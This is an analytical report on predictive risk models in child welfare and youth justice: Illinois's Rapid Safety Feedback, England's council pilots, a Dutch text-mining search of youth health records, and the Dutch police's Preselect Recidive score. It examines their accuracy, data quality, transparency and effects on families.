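In Illinois, a model from outside contractors did not flag several children who then died, and the state dropped it in 2017. In England, a research centre built models from four councils' records and tested them on past cases before any social worker relied on them. None of the models met the standard the researchers had set beforehand, and the centre published the results in 2020.

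### A score for death or serious injury

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) hired two Florida organisations, the non-profit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. Their programme, Rapid Safety Feedback, gave a score from 1 to 100 to each child named in an abuse allegation to the state's hotline. DCFS said the score rated the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years, according to a Chicago Tribune investigation quoted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017).

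This outcome measures harm more directly than the removals that Allegheny County's tool predicts, but it is also much rarer. In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, a review for the US health department, Teixeira and Boyas (2017) found that agencies usually adopted this kind of prediction after a high-profile tragedy. Some interviewees thought the method would suit more common problems better.

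Eckerd had developed the programme in Hillsborough County, Florida, where it had held a $65 million annual contract to run child welfare services since 2012. It told Illinois that the programme's results there were "remarkable". The Chronicle of Social Change, a child-welfare news site, reported that Florida adopted the programme statewide and that Oklahoma, Maine and Connecticut also adopted it. The Tribune put the Illinois contract at $375,000, and the Associated Press (2017) put the programme's cost at $366,000.

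### More than 4,100 children at 90% or above

The Tribune obtained DCFS's internal data under the state's public records law. The model had assigned more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or serious injury. For 369 of them, all under nine years old, the probability was 100%. The newspaper reported that the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

If these figures had been accurate probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have been killed or badly injured within two years. No model can predict any child's future with certainty, so the scores of 100% alone should have made the agency question what the numbers meant.

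Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment, and were not probabilities. Eckerd admitted that the wording on the DCFS portal was confusing and said it had corrected the wording as soon as it learned of the problem. The difference matters to a caseworker because a child's case can closely match those of children who died and still be very unlikely to end in death, since many families share the same history and almost all of their children survive.

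Eckerd also objected that 4,100 was less than 3% of the 150,000 or more cases it had analysed over two years. That is a fair point about workload, since it means about 40 children a week across a large state. But it does not show that the flags were right, and Eckerd did not say in its reply how many of the 4,100 children came to harm.

Eckerd intended the scores for experienced staff trained in the model, who would review a case and then work with the caseworker. But in Illinois, caseworkers received the alerts directly. A full-time reviewer who re-reads 40 files a week can treat a high score as a reason to look again, but a caseworker with a full load of families who reads that a child is 90% likely to die or be badly hurt has to decide what to do that day.

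### Deaths without a warning

Semaj Crosby was 17 months old when she was found dead under a couch at her home in Joliet Township in April 2017. DCFS had investigated the family at least ten times and was providing "intact family" services, which support parents while their children stay at home. She did not have a high-risk score, and neither did Itachi Boyle, another child under two who died after several investigations and a referral to the same services.

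Beverly Walker became the department's director after George Sheldon resigned in June 2017, and she ended the programme that December. "Predictive analytics (wasn't) predicting any of the bad cases," she told the Tribune.

Her remark is the nearest thing to a public evaluation of the Illinois programme, and it isn't backed by any figures. Two missed deaths can't show what share of endangered children a model misses. DCFS already held the scores and its own child death records, so it could have worked that out by listing every scored child who was later killed or severely injured and counting how many had high scores. Without that count, the deaths prove that the model missed children its buyers most wanted it to find, but not that it did worse than staff would have done without it.

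Staff had investigated Semaj's family so often that they did not need a score to know about it. As with the girl in Mie, the agency already had the information that should have worried its staff.

The state's records may also have been missing part of a family's history. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) lists data-entry errors, missing information and rules that erased "unfounded" reports among the faults. After dropping the programme, DCFS set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and considered seeking a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. If the department had erased most of a child's earlier investigations, the model would have scored a much shorter history than the family had. Keeping such records also has a drawback, because allegations against parents whom investigators cleared would carry into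 every later score.

### What happens when a vendor holds the method

Walker blamed the predictions, while Eckerd said that DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied and that accurate information would have produced different results. Both could have been partly right. To find out, someone would have needed the state's records of the children who died and the vendor's model, so that they could correct the records, run the model again and see whether the scores changed.

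De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated Allegheny County's faulty scores. Nobody published a similar analysis for Illinois, so the public had only the accounts of two organisations that blamed each other.

A year before the programme ended, Morisy (2016), in *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, asked the state for the software, the data used to train it, instructions for staff and any study of its accuracy. DCFS sent a letter and two redacted contracts. The files do not show whether DCFS withheld an accuracy study or, worse, had never received one.

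Child Welfare Monitor's *A potentially lifesaving algorithm in Allegheny County, PA* attributes the programme's end instead to the owners' refusal to share the model's details. Walker mentioned only the model's poor predictions to the press. The blog generally favours predictive models, so it had no obvious motive to make a vendor look secretive, but no other account here gives this reason.

Illinois was not unusual in depending on a vendor. The agencies that Teixeira and Boyas interviewed said they lacked the staff to build or maintain models themselves, and worried about losing control if they hired someone else. None would comment on its model's accuracy, saying it was too early to be confident. That caution is reasonable, but agencies were already showing scores to staff or planning to.

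The official finding of fault in Illinois concerned how the state bought the model. Sheldon, who was director when the state hired Eckerd, had worked closely with the organisation in Florida and gave it the work without competitive bidding. In July 2017 two inspectors general found that he and the department had committed mismanagement by classifying the deal as a grant, according to a Tribune passage posted beneath Miller's article. This let DCFS avoid the state's open-bidding rules. Competition would not necessarily have produced a better model, but it would have given the state a chance to ask each bidder for error rates on Illinois children and for the right to inspect the method.

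### The English pilots

Local councils run children's social care in England, and by the late 2010s some were trying out predictive models. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, wanted to test the method openly. Its invitation to councils, *What Works Centre Expression of Interest*, described the aim as understanding the strengths and limitations of the approach. Councils that took part had to share case notes and outcomes and complete a data-protection assessment.

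Four councils took part, one each from the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. Over 18 months the centre's researchers, among them Vicky Clayton and Michael Sanders, built models from three to seven years of each council's records. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes for the models to predict that would help when social workers decide whether to step in. The eight outcomes below come from Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. A child protection plan is a council's formal plan for a child at risk of significant harm, and a looked-after child is in the council's care.

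| Starting point | Outcome the model predicted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Case closed with no further action | New referral that escalates to statutory intervention | Within 12 months |
| Case closed with no further action | Case open again, but below statutory intervention | Within 12 months |
| Contact with the council | Child protection plan or beyond | Within 6 months |
| Contact with the council | Child protection plan or beyond | 6 to 12 months |
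| Referral | Child protection plan or beyond | 3 months to 2 years |
| Family completes early help (voluntary support) | Referral to statutory services | Within 12 months |
| Manager signs off an assessment | Child protection plan | 1 to 12 months |
| Manager signs off an assessment | Child becomes looked after | 1 to 12 months |

All eight are proxy outcomes, so the study would count a low prediction as correct for any child whose danger the council never noticed.

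The researchers tested four versions of the model for each outcome, with and without the text of social workers' reports, and with different ways of dividing the records for training and testing. In some versions, the model learned only from earlier cases and then predicted later ones. This imitates real use, in which an agency fits a model to past cases and applies it to new ones. A random split is an easier test, because the model can learn from cases handled in the same months, by the same staff and under the same rules as the test cases. A model that does well on a random split can still fail after a council reorganises its teams.

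### The standard and the results

Before starting the analysis, the researchers decided that a model would count as a success if its average precision exceeded 0.65. They said they would want a higher score before putting a model into practice. Average precision summarises how often a model's flags are right across all possible thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that ranked cases at random would score about the same as the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. The base rates ranged from 2% to 17%, and seven of the eight were 7% or lower, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021).

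None of the models passed. CYP Now reports 24 models, although eight outcomes in four versions would make 32. On average, the models missed four in five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Community Care gives these averages for the whole study, without separate figures for the versions tested on later cases.

If 500 children in 10,000 cases went on to have the outcome, a base rate within the range of most of the pilots, a model with these average errors would flag 250 children. It would be right about 100 of them and miss the other 400 who had the outcome. Picking 250 cases at random would find only 12 or 13 of the 500. The models were therefore better than random selection, but a council using this one would have had a reassuring result for 400 children who were about to need protection. The researchers warned that low predictions could discourage social workers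 from following up valid concerns.

The English test was also demanding. In Allegheny County, only about 55% of the referrals with the highest possible score led to a placement, so that tool would almost certainly have failed the test too, even though the outcome it predicted was much more common. The English results are good evidence that these models could not be trusted to sort children into safe and unsafe. They are weaker evidence on whether a score could help a worker who also reads the file, as scores seem to have done in Colorado, because the pilots did not show scores to social workers making decisions. The researchers said they had not set out to settle whether machine learning could ever work in children's social care.

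Ten of the 24 models had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called this an "easy win" because it mostly reflected the models' ability to recognise the many children who were not at risk. The choice of measure can make a weak tool look excellent. According to an earlier article in Community Care, Somerset council had reported "a success rate of 95%" for an algorithm for spotting recurring cases. If that meant the share of all cases classified correctly, it would be unremarkable for a rare outcome.

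### Whether case notes helped

The researchers expected social workers' written reports to improve the predictions. They used software to turn the text into data that a model could learn from. Adding this data improved the predictions for some outcomes and worsened them for others.

Sanders was surprised, because his earlier work in a single borough had found that text greatly improved predictions. He thought the likely reason for the new result was that staff leave, and recording systems and ways of working change, so the same words mean something different a few years later. The same problem could arise in Japan, where the government hopes a tool based on case notes will do better than the questionnaire it abandoned.

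For just over half of the models, the researchers thought that adding cases could improve the predictions, but that adding older ones was unlikely to. A small council cannot easily get additional recent cases without pooling its records with those of neighbouring councils, which would mix different thresholds and recording habits.

Sanders told Community Care that anyone who said predictive analytics worked now had to publish how effective their models were, and he promised to release the pilots' code so that others could check it for mistakes. Shafiq, chief executive of Xantura, which sells such systems to councils, responded by arguing in *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes for children* that the approach could work in practice. He also welcomed the more hopeful foreword that England's children's commissioner had written for the study.

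### The ethics review and its conditions

What Works for Children's Social Care (2020) also commissioned an ethics review and published it in January 2020, eight months before the pilots' results. David Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford's Rees Centre examined whether and when it is ethical to use machine learning in children's social care. They drew on existing ethical frameworks, a discussion with 31 participants and a workshop with ten family members who had experience of the system, according to Foundations' *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*.

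The reviewers set conditions for using the models rather than rejecting them outright. These included ethical oversight, national standards, better data, and training for the staff who record and use it, according to the University of Oxford's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children's social care*. People likely to be affected should take part, with their consent, in developing a system. Community Care reported that the reviewers also wanted data scientists to spend more of their effort on why families come to need social workers, and to find ways of including a family's strengths as well as its problems.

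The last condition directly affects accuracy, as Japan's trial showed when its scores came out too high. English records have a similar bias if social workers mainly write down what goes wrong.

The consent condition is harder to meet. Families in a workshop can agree to help design a tool, but a parent whom a neighbour has reported is in no position to refuse a score. The review's conditions also concern how people build and govern a model, so a council could meet all of them with a model that missed four children in five. The pilots filled that gap by setting a performance threshold in advance.

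The pilots' researchers polled 129 social workers, and 34% thought that nobody should use predictive analytics in their work at all. Only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families who might benefit from early help.

### How each failure came to light

In Illinois, the evidence came from children's deaths, caseworkers' complaints and a newspaper's request for records, after DCFS had been scoring children for about two years. In England, researchers tested the models on past cases whose outcomes the councils already knew, so the models' mistakes harmed no families. Japan also tested its model before release, but compared the scores with senior staff's opinions rather than with known outcomes.

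Illinois could have run the English kind of test. It had years of hotline reports. Before any caseworker saw an alert, a contractor could have fitted the model to the older reports, scored the newer ones, and compared those scores with the deaths and severe injuries that had already occurred. This would probably have shown that the 100% scores were wrong, because some of those children would have been alive and unharmed two years later. The small number of deaths would have limited what the test could show about missed cases.

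England, like Illinois, had a tool in use that failed. The London borough of Hackney commissioned an Early Help Profiling System from Xantura and dropped it in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". That phrase leaves it unclear whether the system missed children, flagged too many or went unused. The pilots' models also failed, but their error rates were public, so other councils could learn from them.

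### Wider use, with few published error rates

American policy has moved towards wider use of predictive models since Illinois gave up its programme. In 2026 the federal government encouraged more agencies to adopt them, and FREOPP (2026) called for the same, with a framework that includes transparency and accountability. It argues that "a system cannot protect what it cannot see". That is true of children whose records sit unread in another agency's files, but it does not explain the death of Semaj Crosby, whose family the state had investigated at least ten times.

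In England, the Department for Education said in 2020 that it expected more councils to use machine learning. The department's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) sets out ten stages, from defining the problem to retiring the tool, including an ethics check before design and testing before use. It covers many of the recommendations from the ethics review and the pilots, but it is non-statutory, so councils do not have to follow it.

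Many councils buy their systems from outside companies, and several may end up with essentially the same product, according to the Local Government Association's *Using predictive analytics in local public services*. A hidden fault could therefore affect children in many places. Councils that share a product could also split the cost of one independent trial, provided their contracts let them publish the results.

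Sanders asked for published error rates, but few have appeared, so a council choosing a product in 2026 has little to compare it with. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 37 studies of predictive analytics in children's services and found that most of the models lacked transparency, with little information about how they were developed or how often they were wrong. The studies rarely examined the harm that wrongful flags do to families, yet many included predictions of rapid expansion using linked records.

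## The Netherlands: a search of youth health records and the liaison officer who receives the results

A Dutch project relied much more heavily on written notes than the English pilots, in which social workers' notes improved some predictions and worsened others. Its algorithm searches municipal health services' files on young children for signs of abuse that a doctor or nurse wrote down but never registered as a suspicion. In the later Dutch pilots, a liaison officer, or *aandachtsfunctionaris*, read and judged the flagged files. According to Skipr, a Dutch news site for the health sector, the project's backers expected to find 2,500 missed suspicions a year.

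The people who write these notes see nearly every child. A Dutch child visits the municipal health service about 15 times before the age of four, for vaccinations, measurements and advice. The algorithm therefore works on the general population, where Munro expected wrongful flags to be most common, rather than on reported families.

### How the algorithm learned from the notes

Amrit, Paauw and colleagues (2016), in *Using text mining and machine learning for detection of child abuse*, describe the model they built for the Amsterdam service from the files of 13,170 children born in 2010. The notes from each visit averaged about 42 words. One example records a healthy baby, a mother with chronic bronchitis and advice about when to start on fruit.

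The files also contain a field that staff should mark whenever they presume abuse. Staff had marked it for 628 children, and the researchers added 29 whose field was blank but whose files showed the kind of abuse involved. The model learned to recognise these 657 children, who made up 5% of the group. Its proxy outcome was therefore a professional's recorded suspicion, which is a less direct measure of harm than a court-ordered removal.

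The service believed that staff marked the field for only 25% to 30% of the children they should have. Some were afraid of being wrong and losing the parents' trust, while others took action without registering anything. If the estimate is right, between 2,200 and 2,600 of these children should have had the mark, or 17% to 20% of all children born that year. That share is so large that the service must have had a broad idea of presumed abuse. In a survey of youth health staff by Visscher, Staal and van Stel (2020), 96% reported one or more fears, and 92% thought they would handle child abuse better with more time for follow-up.

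Before training the model, the researchers expanded the staff's abbreviations, removed dates and numbers, and reduced each word to its stem. They deleted common words but kept "not" and "no", so that "not good" would not become "good". They gave more weight to words that were frequent in one child's notes but rare in other children's. For training they used half of the marked children and an equal number of unmarked ones, because a training set with the real ratio of one to twenty gave much worse results.

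The best version averaged two models, one for the text and one for structured data such as the mother's age, the clinic the family used most, and the countries where the child and both parents were born. Amrit and colleagues found that some countries were associated with suspicion, mainly because so few children came from each. This is a good reason to leave country of birth out, since one family's record can raise the score of the next family from the same country. The model may also copy any tendency among staff to suspect some parents more readily than others.

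### What the accuracy figures measure

The combined model flagged 87% of the children whom staff had marked (its sensitivity) when tested on children outside its training data. Its AUC was 0.914, higher than that of Allegheny County's tool or the Danish model. Its precision was only 18.7%, so about four out of five flags were for children staff had not marked. These figures imply that the model flagged roughly one child in five.

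If staff had left most suspected children unmarked, many of the apparently wrongful flags could be right. To check, the service's liaison officer for child abuse re-read 20 files that the model had flagged and staff had not marked. She thought staff should have marked 13 of them. She had doubts about five others but would still have registered a suspicion. The remaining two children had autism and a severe speech delay. She also re-read nine files that staff had marked and the model had not flagged. She agreed with staff on five of these, including a case of domestic violence, so the model had missed them. In the other four, she thought staff had been wrong to suspect abuse.

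She judged between 65% and 90% of the disputed flags to be right, depending on how the doubtful files are counted. But the sample is so small that even if 18 out of 20 were right, the true share among all such files could be below 70%. She also wrote the service's policy on registering abuse and audited the doctors on it, so she probably favoured registering more. Amrit and colleagues say the exercise was meant to win staff acceptance and does not validate the model.

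More important for the project's purpose, the officer also found that in many of these cases staff had already taken appropriate action but had not registered the suspicion. Flagging these cases corrects the records and helps the service count them, but it does not bring help to a child whom everyone had overlooked.

Skipr reports that in the later pilots, in Amsterdam and Groningen, a liaison officer again judged the algorithm's suspicions and found roughly 80% of them right. The figure is much higher than 18.7% because it instead measures how often an officer who reads a flagged file agrees that there are grounds for suspicion. Skipr does not give the number of files, and the 80% does not measure how many children the algorithm missed.

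The 87% sensitivity is not a reliable measure of how many children the model misses either, because it covers only children whom staff had marked. Those children are probably the easiest to find, since a nurse who registers a suspicion is also likely to write about it openly. The model also read notes from all four years, including those that staff wrote after they became suspicious, so it may have learned to recognise concerns that staff were already following up rather than the early signs of one.

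The expected 2,500 suspicions a year are also hard to reconcile with the 2016 results. At the accuracy Amrit and colleagues measured, their model would have flagged about 2,250 unmarked children from a single birth year in Amsterdam. The later version presumably covered fewer files or used a higher threshold, which would have missed more children.

### Who sees the result, and whether anyone uses it now

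In the 2016 design, the doctor or nurse saw the result first. If the model flagged possible abuse, a pop-up warning would appear when they closed the child's file. Staff saw about 650 young children a day, so a model that flags one in five would have produced around 130 warnings a day. The software returned a prediction without showing which words had led to it. Staff could mark a warning as right or wrong, and the model's next round of training would use their answers. A doctor who dismissed a justified warning would therefore have trained the model not to flag similar children.

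Sending the flags to a liaison officer instead, as in the pilots, brings in someone who did not write the notes and can see files from several colleagues side by side. The project planned to keep feeding results back into the algorithm to raise its accuracy. If those results come only from flagged files, they will help reduce wrongful flags but provide no information about the children the algorithm misses.

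Neither Amrit and colleagues nor Skipr gives a legal basis for the search. Health records have special protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and a service needs legal grounds both for training a model on old files and for running it on the files of children now in its care. The researchers removed names and other identifying details, but the service could still trace results back to individual children, so the data were not strictly anonymous. The reporting law requires staff to act once they suspect abuse, but it is much less clear that it allows a service to search children's files when nobody suspects abuse.

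It is not clear that parents' consent provides a legal basis for the search. At the first contacts, Groningen staff ask parents for permission to share vaccination data and to use data for scientific research, according to GGD Groningen's *Bijlage 10A* (2026), a description of the service's record system written for a tender. The document does not mention asking parents about searching the notes for abuse, and agreeing to research is different from agreeing to a search that could lead to a call from the health service. The Netherlands Centre for Youth Health (NCJ), one of the project's main partners, publishes a privacy guide for the sector, which NCJ's *Juridische toolkit* (2026) updates for changes in the law. A published legal basis for the algorithm would belong in that guidance.

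It is uncertain whether any service uses the algorithm in 2026. Amrit and colleagues wrote that they had connected their model to the Amsterdam service's software, but also called it a prototype. According to an undated Skipr report, the NCJ and the Groningen service were preparing to introduce the algorithm while still looking for money to train it and the staff. The Groningen tender document of 4 March 2026 lists the functions of the current record system and the improvements the service wants. Neither list includes a search for signs of abuse, which suggests that Groningen does not use one in its daily work.

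The same document describes a simpler obstacle to noticing abuse, which is that Groningen staff cannot look back at colleagues' earlier notes while recording a visit. A nurse who could see four years of notes on one screen might connect a bruise with an earlier concern without an algorithm.

### The five steps of the reporting code

Since 2013 Dutch law has required organisations in health care, education, childcare, youth services, social support, local government and justice to have a reporting code for domestic violence and child abuse. Their staff must follow it when they suspect either. The government tightened the rules in 2019. Bastiaansen, Wever and van Dijk (2026), in *Voorwaarden voor het optimaal functioneren van de aandachtsfunctionaris huiselijk geweld en kindermishandeling*, set out the five steps:

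1. The professional lists the signs. This includes a "child check", meant to identify children in risky situations early.
2. The professional consults an expert colleague and, if in doubt, asks Veilig Thuis ("Safe at Home"), the national advice and reporting centre.
3. The professional discusses the concerns with the people involved and, if necessary, with the child.
4. The professional weighs the danger, using a framework of five questions that help to decide whether to report and whether the professional can provide or arrange help.
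5. The professional and Veilig Thuis decide together whether a report is necessary and whether help is also possible without one.

The expert colleague at step two is usually the liaison officer. According to Knapp Advisory Services' *Verkennend onderzoek* (2020), a study for the health ministry, the colleague can also be a peer or someone from a professional association. Anyone can use the title of liaison officer, even without training. Doctors have their own version of the code, which requires them to consult Veilig Thuis as well. The youth health sector's guideline, TNO's *JGZ-richtlijn Kindermishandeling* (2016), predates the 2019 rules and carries a notice that the national code takes precedence.

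The code starts when a professional notices something. Knapp Advisory Services point out that staff who see no signs have nothing to discuss with a liaison officer. Some experienced staff also skip the conversation because they believe they can handle the case alone. The strongest argument for the algorithm is that it could bring the officer files that no colleague would have brought.

### What the officer does with a flagged file

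After a flag, the officer approaches the professional, which is the reverse of the usual order. Skipr reports only that an officer assessed the flags, but the code indicates what should happen next.

The officer first reads the whole file, which is quick because the notes from a child's first four years average about 600 words. The officer looks for observations that might justify a suspicion, for an innocent explanation such as a speech delay, and for signs that a colleague has already acted. The notes may mix facts with opinions, which makes it harder to tell what somebody saw. Officers in other sectors told Bastiaansen and colleagues that their co-workers' reports often contained judgements instead of descriptions.

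Next, the officer speaks to the doctor or nurse who wrote the notes. This conversation replaces step two. The professional may know things that are not in the file, for example that a grandmother has moved in or that the family already has a support worker. They may also have forgotten a remark from two years ago that looks more serious when read with a later one.

If the concern remains, somebody has to talk to the family. Knapp Advisory Services found that some liaison officers only advise their colleague, while others take over the whole reporting process. Advising makes sense because the doctor or nurse knows the parents and will see the child again. Bastiaansen and colleagues also recommend letting professionals carry out the steps themselves, so that they learn how and feel responsible. Taking over makes more sense when the professional is too afraid to raise the matter or has left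 the service.

According to Skipr, the project still had to work out how to discuss a flag with parents and how parents would feel about a false one. A parent can respond more easily to "I noticed at the last two visits that she flinched" than to "the computer selected your daughter's file", so the professional should raise the observations rather than the flag. If the parents ask why the subject has come up now, the professional should answer honestly and tell them that software picked out the file.

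The officer or the professional can ask Veilig Thuis for advice at any point. If they make a report, Veilig Thuis collects information, assesses the child's safety and decides what to do next. That can mean a conversation, a referral to professional help or, in some cases, an investigation.

Finally, the code requires a written account of every step from the first sign to the outcome. For a flag that leads nowhere, a useful entry gives the date, what the officer read, whom they spoke to and why they found no grounds for concern. This protects the family from the same question six months later and gives the next reader something to check if new signs appear.

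### Time, authority and training

The research firm Regioplan surveyed 1,429 liaison officers for their national association and interviewed some of them in groups (Bastiaansen and colleagues). The table gives the main findings on what the role needs.

| What the role needs | What officers reported |
|---|---|
| Time | 64% have no fixed hours for the role; 89% spend at most four hours a week on it |
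| Access to files | 80% may read the files; 72% may write in them |
| Training | 93% take training every year; 23% do not consider themselves expert enough |
| Support from the top | 50% feel fully or largely supported by their directors or board |
| Cooperation with Veilig Thuis | 39% are satisfied; 45% say it does not go well |

The training figure is probably too high for officers in general, because 87% of those who replied belong to the association, which requires its members to take yearly training.

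Although 63% of the officers said they had enough hours, lack of time was also the most common problem, named by 44%. Bastiaansen and colleagues explain this by noting that many officers do only part of the job. They respond when a colleague brings them a case, often dropping their other work, but seldom get round to training colleagues or discussing the code with managers. About a third said they lacked the time to investigate signs carefully, and this complaint was especially common at municipal health services, where the algorithm would send its flags.

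The evidence on officers' authority at those services is less clear. According to the study's main text, officers there feel they have relatively little power over files, but the annex lists the same services among those with good arrangements. Only 27 officers from municipal health services replied, so neither statement is strong evidence. An officer who receives flags but can't open and write in every file could not do the work described above.

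Dutch law does not require organisations to appoint a liaison officer and sets no standard for the role. Bastiaansen and colleagues recommend making it a formal position with its own tasks and hours, because managers can more easily protect time for a position than for a duty added to someone's existing job. Outside pressure can help, as it has in hospitals, where a professional standard calls for a trained officer with sufficient hours and budget, and inspectors ask about it. Hospital officers report having more time and board support.

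English schools work under stricter rules. Statutory guidance requires each one to appoint a designated safeguarding lead from its senior leadership team and to put the role in the lead's job description. The school must provide the time, money and training the lead needs, and the lead remains responsible even when deputies do part of the work. In the Netherlands, only 17% of secondary schools had a liaison officer, according to a survey that Bastiaansen and colleagues cite. A senior leader can also change a colleague's timetable or insist on a referral, which a Dutch teacher doing the liaison job in a few spare hours usually cannot. But the English guidance sets no minimum number of hours, so a lead who is also a deputy head can be just as short of time.

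### Why the officer is only a partial safeguard

Families are better protected when a trained person reads every flagged file before anyone contacts them. The officer in Amsterdam recognised the child with autism and the child with a speech delay, and would have spared both families a painful conversation. How much this protects families depends on how many files are flagged, what happens to officers who dismiss a flag, and which files they never receive.

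If the 2,500 suspicions a year are those that remain after the officer's check, and 80% of flags are right, officers would have to assess about 3,125 files, including 625 wrongful flags. At an hour per file, including the conversation with the colleague, this would take up all the liaison time of 17 officers who each have four hours a week. Several services could share that work without much difficulty. But with the 2016 model's threshold, Amsterdam alone would need 12 or 13 such officers for the flags from one birth year, and they would have no time left for colleagues who come to them with their own concerns.

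Each confirmed suspicion then leads to a conversation with the family, perhaps a report, and follow-up. Officers already describe long waits at Veilig Thuis and replies so short that they can't tell whether the child is safe, such as a message that appropriate help is in place. More suspicions would lengthen the queue unless Veilig Thuis also got more staff. Overloaded officers may also start to approve or dismiss flags after a glance, without really checking them.

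An officer who dismisses a flag takes a personal risk. If an officer correctly dismisses 99 flags in a year and wrongly dismisses one, and that child is later badly hurt, an inquiry would see a warning, a signature and an injured child. It would be unlikely to look at the other 99 files, some of which may have contained equally worrying notes about children who were fine. Knowing the outcome makes the warning look much clearer than it was. Officers who expect to be judged this way have good reason to send doubtful cases on to Veilig Thuis, and the families in those cases would suffer for it. An inquiry could judge the officer more fairly by giving several experienced colleagues the file as it stood when the officer dismissed it, mixed with other dismissed files, and asking what they would have done.

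Unread flags are a problem for the organisation because a service can no longer say that no one had connected the notes when its own system holds a dated warning. Before switching on the search, a service that can't assess its flags within a week or two should raise the threshold or hire more people, and decide who answers for the backlog.

The largest gap concerns children whom the algorithm does not flag. Some of their notes contain no trace of abuse because nobody noticed any or because the family stopped coming. Staff would have written very little about the girl in Tsu once she stopped attending nursery. Notes were longer when staff suspected abuse, and the model used note length as an input, so it was less likely to flag a child with short notes. The search could also make notes less informative. School staff told Bastiaansen and colleagues that they hold back from recording suspicions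 because parents can read the file, and doctors may become equally cautious if they know that software searches their notes.

Nobody in Amsterdam re-read files that neither the staff nor the model had marked, so the nine missed cases that the officer examined were all children whom staff had already marked. Managers may also assume that children the search did not flag are not at risk, and staff may look at those children less carefully, as the English researchers feared.

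Re-reading a small random sample of unflagged files would give some idea of what the search misses. If an officer re-read 100 and found no grounds for suspicion in any of them, the service could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of unflagged files contained any. That still allows for up to 300 children with such grounds among the roughly 10,000 in the Amsterdam group whom the model would not have flagged. The officer should read these files mixed in with flagged ones, without knowing which are which, because knowing that the software picked a file may make someone readier to find something in it. A hundred files contain about 60,000 words of notes, a few days' reading.

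## The Netherlands: a police model that scores young people's risk of reoffending

The Dutch police used a model called Preselect Recidive to estimate how likely a young suspect was to come into contact with the police and the courts again because of an offence. The University of Amsterdam developed it in 2013. The police stopped using it in December 2025, eleven months after the investigative website Follow the Money reported that its predictions were often wrong.

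### Whom the police scored, and from which records

The police scored young people whom they questioned about a crime allegedly committed between the ages of 12 and 18, according to the justice ministry's manual for its youth-justice tools (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Handleiding Landelijk Instrumentarium Jeugdstrafrechtketen (LIJ)*, 2025). They did so only if they meant to send the file to the prosecution service or to Halt, an organisation that handles minor offences out of court. When an officer registered an arrested suspect, software searched the past five years of the national police database and calculated the score, without anyone filling in a form. For suspects who came in by appointment, the first score left out the new offence, and correcting it could take up to three hours.

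The model had ten variables. Most concerned the young person's age, sex and own record as a suspect. Others counted police records in which the young person was a bystander, witness or victim, and records that named someone in the same household as a suspect. The software used these variables to place each young person in one of 20 groups. Groups 1 to 8 were low risk, 9 to 14 medium and 15 to 20 high.

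The table applies the manual's rules to invented 16-year-olds. The police suspect each of them of two types of offence, a theft and a public-order offence.

| What else the police have on file | Group | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Boy: nothing | 7 | Low |
| Boy: once the victim or witness of violence in the police's "other" category | 14 | Medium |
| Boy: father at home, once a suspect; boy's own first record at 15 | 9 | Medium |
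| Boy: father at home, once a suspect; boy's own first record at 13, as a witness | 16 | High |
| Girl: any of the above | 3 | Low |

A single incident could produce everything in the fourth row. If a father hits his wife and the police list their 13-year-old son as a witness, the father's record and the date of the son's first record together move the boy from low to high risk three years later. His sister with the same history would stay at low risk.

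Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked whether it was right to count such records. The state secretary for justice, Teun Struycken, replied in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Tweede Kamer, 2025) that the police ran the model only on young people who were suspects themselves, and that research links exposure to crime with reoffending. He added that a suspicion stopped counting after an acquittal or if prosecutors dropped the case because the wrong person had been suspected. He did not mention cases dropped for other reasons, such as weak evidence, so those suspicions may have stayed in the score.

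### What happened after a score

Prosecutors, police and Halt discuss these cases in a joint meeting with the Child Protection Board, a state body that investigates young suspects' circumstances and advises the courts. The prosecutor leads the decision. Under the manual, a medium or high score was enough by itself for the Board to carry out a longer assessment, called the Ritax, as was a serious offence, police custody or a prosecutor's request. If the score was low and the offence was not serious, there was no further assessment unless the prosecutor asked for one, but the prosecutor could still seek a punishment.

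The government described the score less rigidly, as one piece of information that professionals weighed with others. Struycken wrote in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), that people made every decision and that a professional with a tool predicts better than one without. The research behind the second claim is about risk assessment in general and does not show how these meetings used a score displayed in red. In the American county that used colour-coded scores, teams investigated more often when a score was just above the line between orange and red, although nobody had told them to.

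Struycken also denied that the score determined what happened to a young suspect, saying it only helped to decide whether a longer assessment was necessary. But according to a footnote to his answers, the Board investigates only if the prosecutor decides to prosecute, so the assessment is not a neutral extra check. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Lahlah c.s.*, Lahlah (2025) argued that the score could make the difference between having a criminal record and not. That is plausible where the choice between Halt and prosecution is close. Neither side gave a count of cases in which the score tipped that choice.

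The Board also used the score after the meeting, considering it alongside the Ritax when advising prosecutors and judges on a suitable sanction or programme. Judges may not know how far to trust such estimates. De Keijser and van Wingerden (2025) argue in *Het onzekere risico en de beslissing van de rechter* that Dutch courts receive too little information about the tools' margins of error.

### How often the model was wrong

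Follow the Money published its findings on 20 January 2025. According to a briefing by the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verzoek vaste commissie JenV reactie op artikel van Follow the Money* (2025), the investigation found that police and prosecutors ran the model on tens of thousands of young people a year, and that its predictions were often wrong although the consequences could be serious. IJ4EU, a fund that supported the investigation, reports that a statistical analysis found low predictive value and many false positives. Four Radboud University researchers called the model's predictive value limited and its possible consequences risky, but Struycken disagreed.

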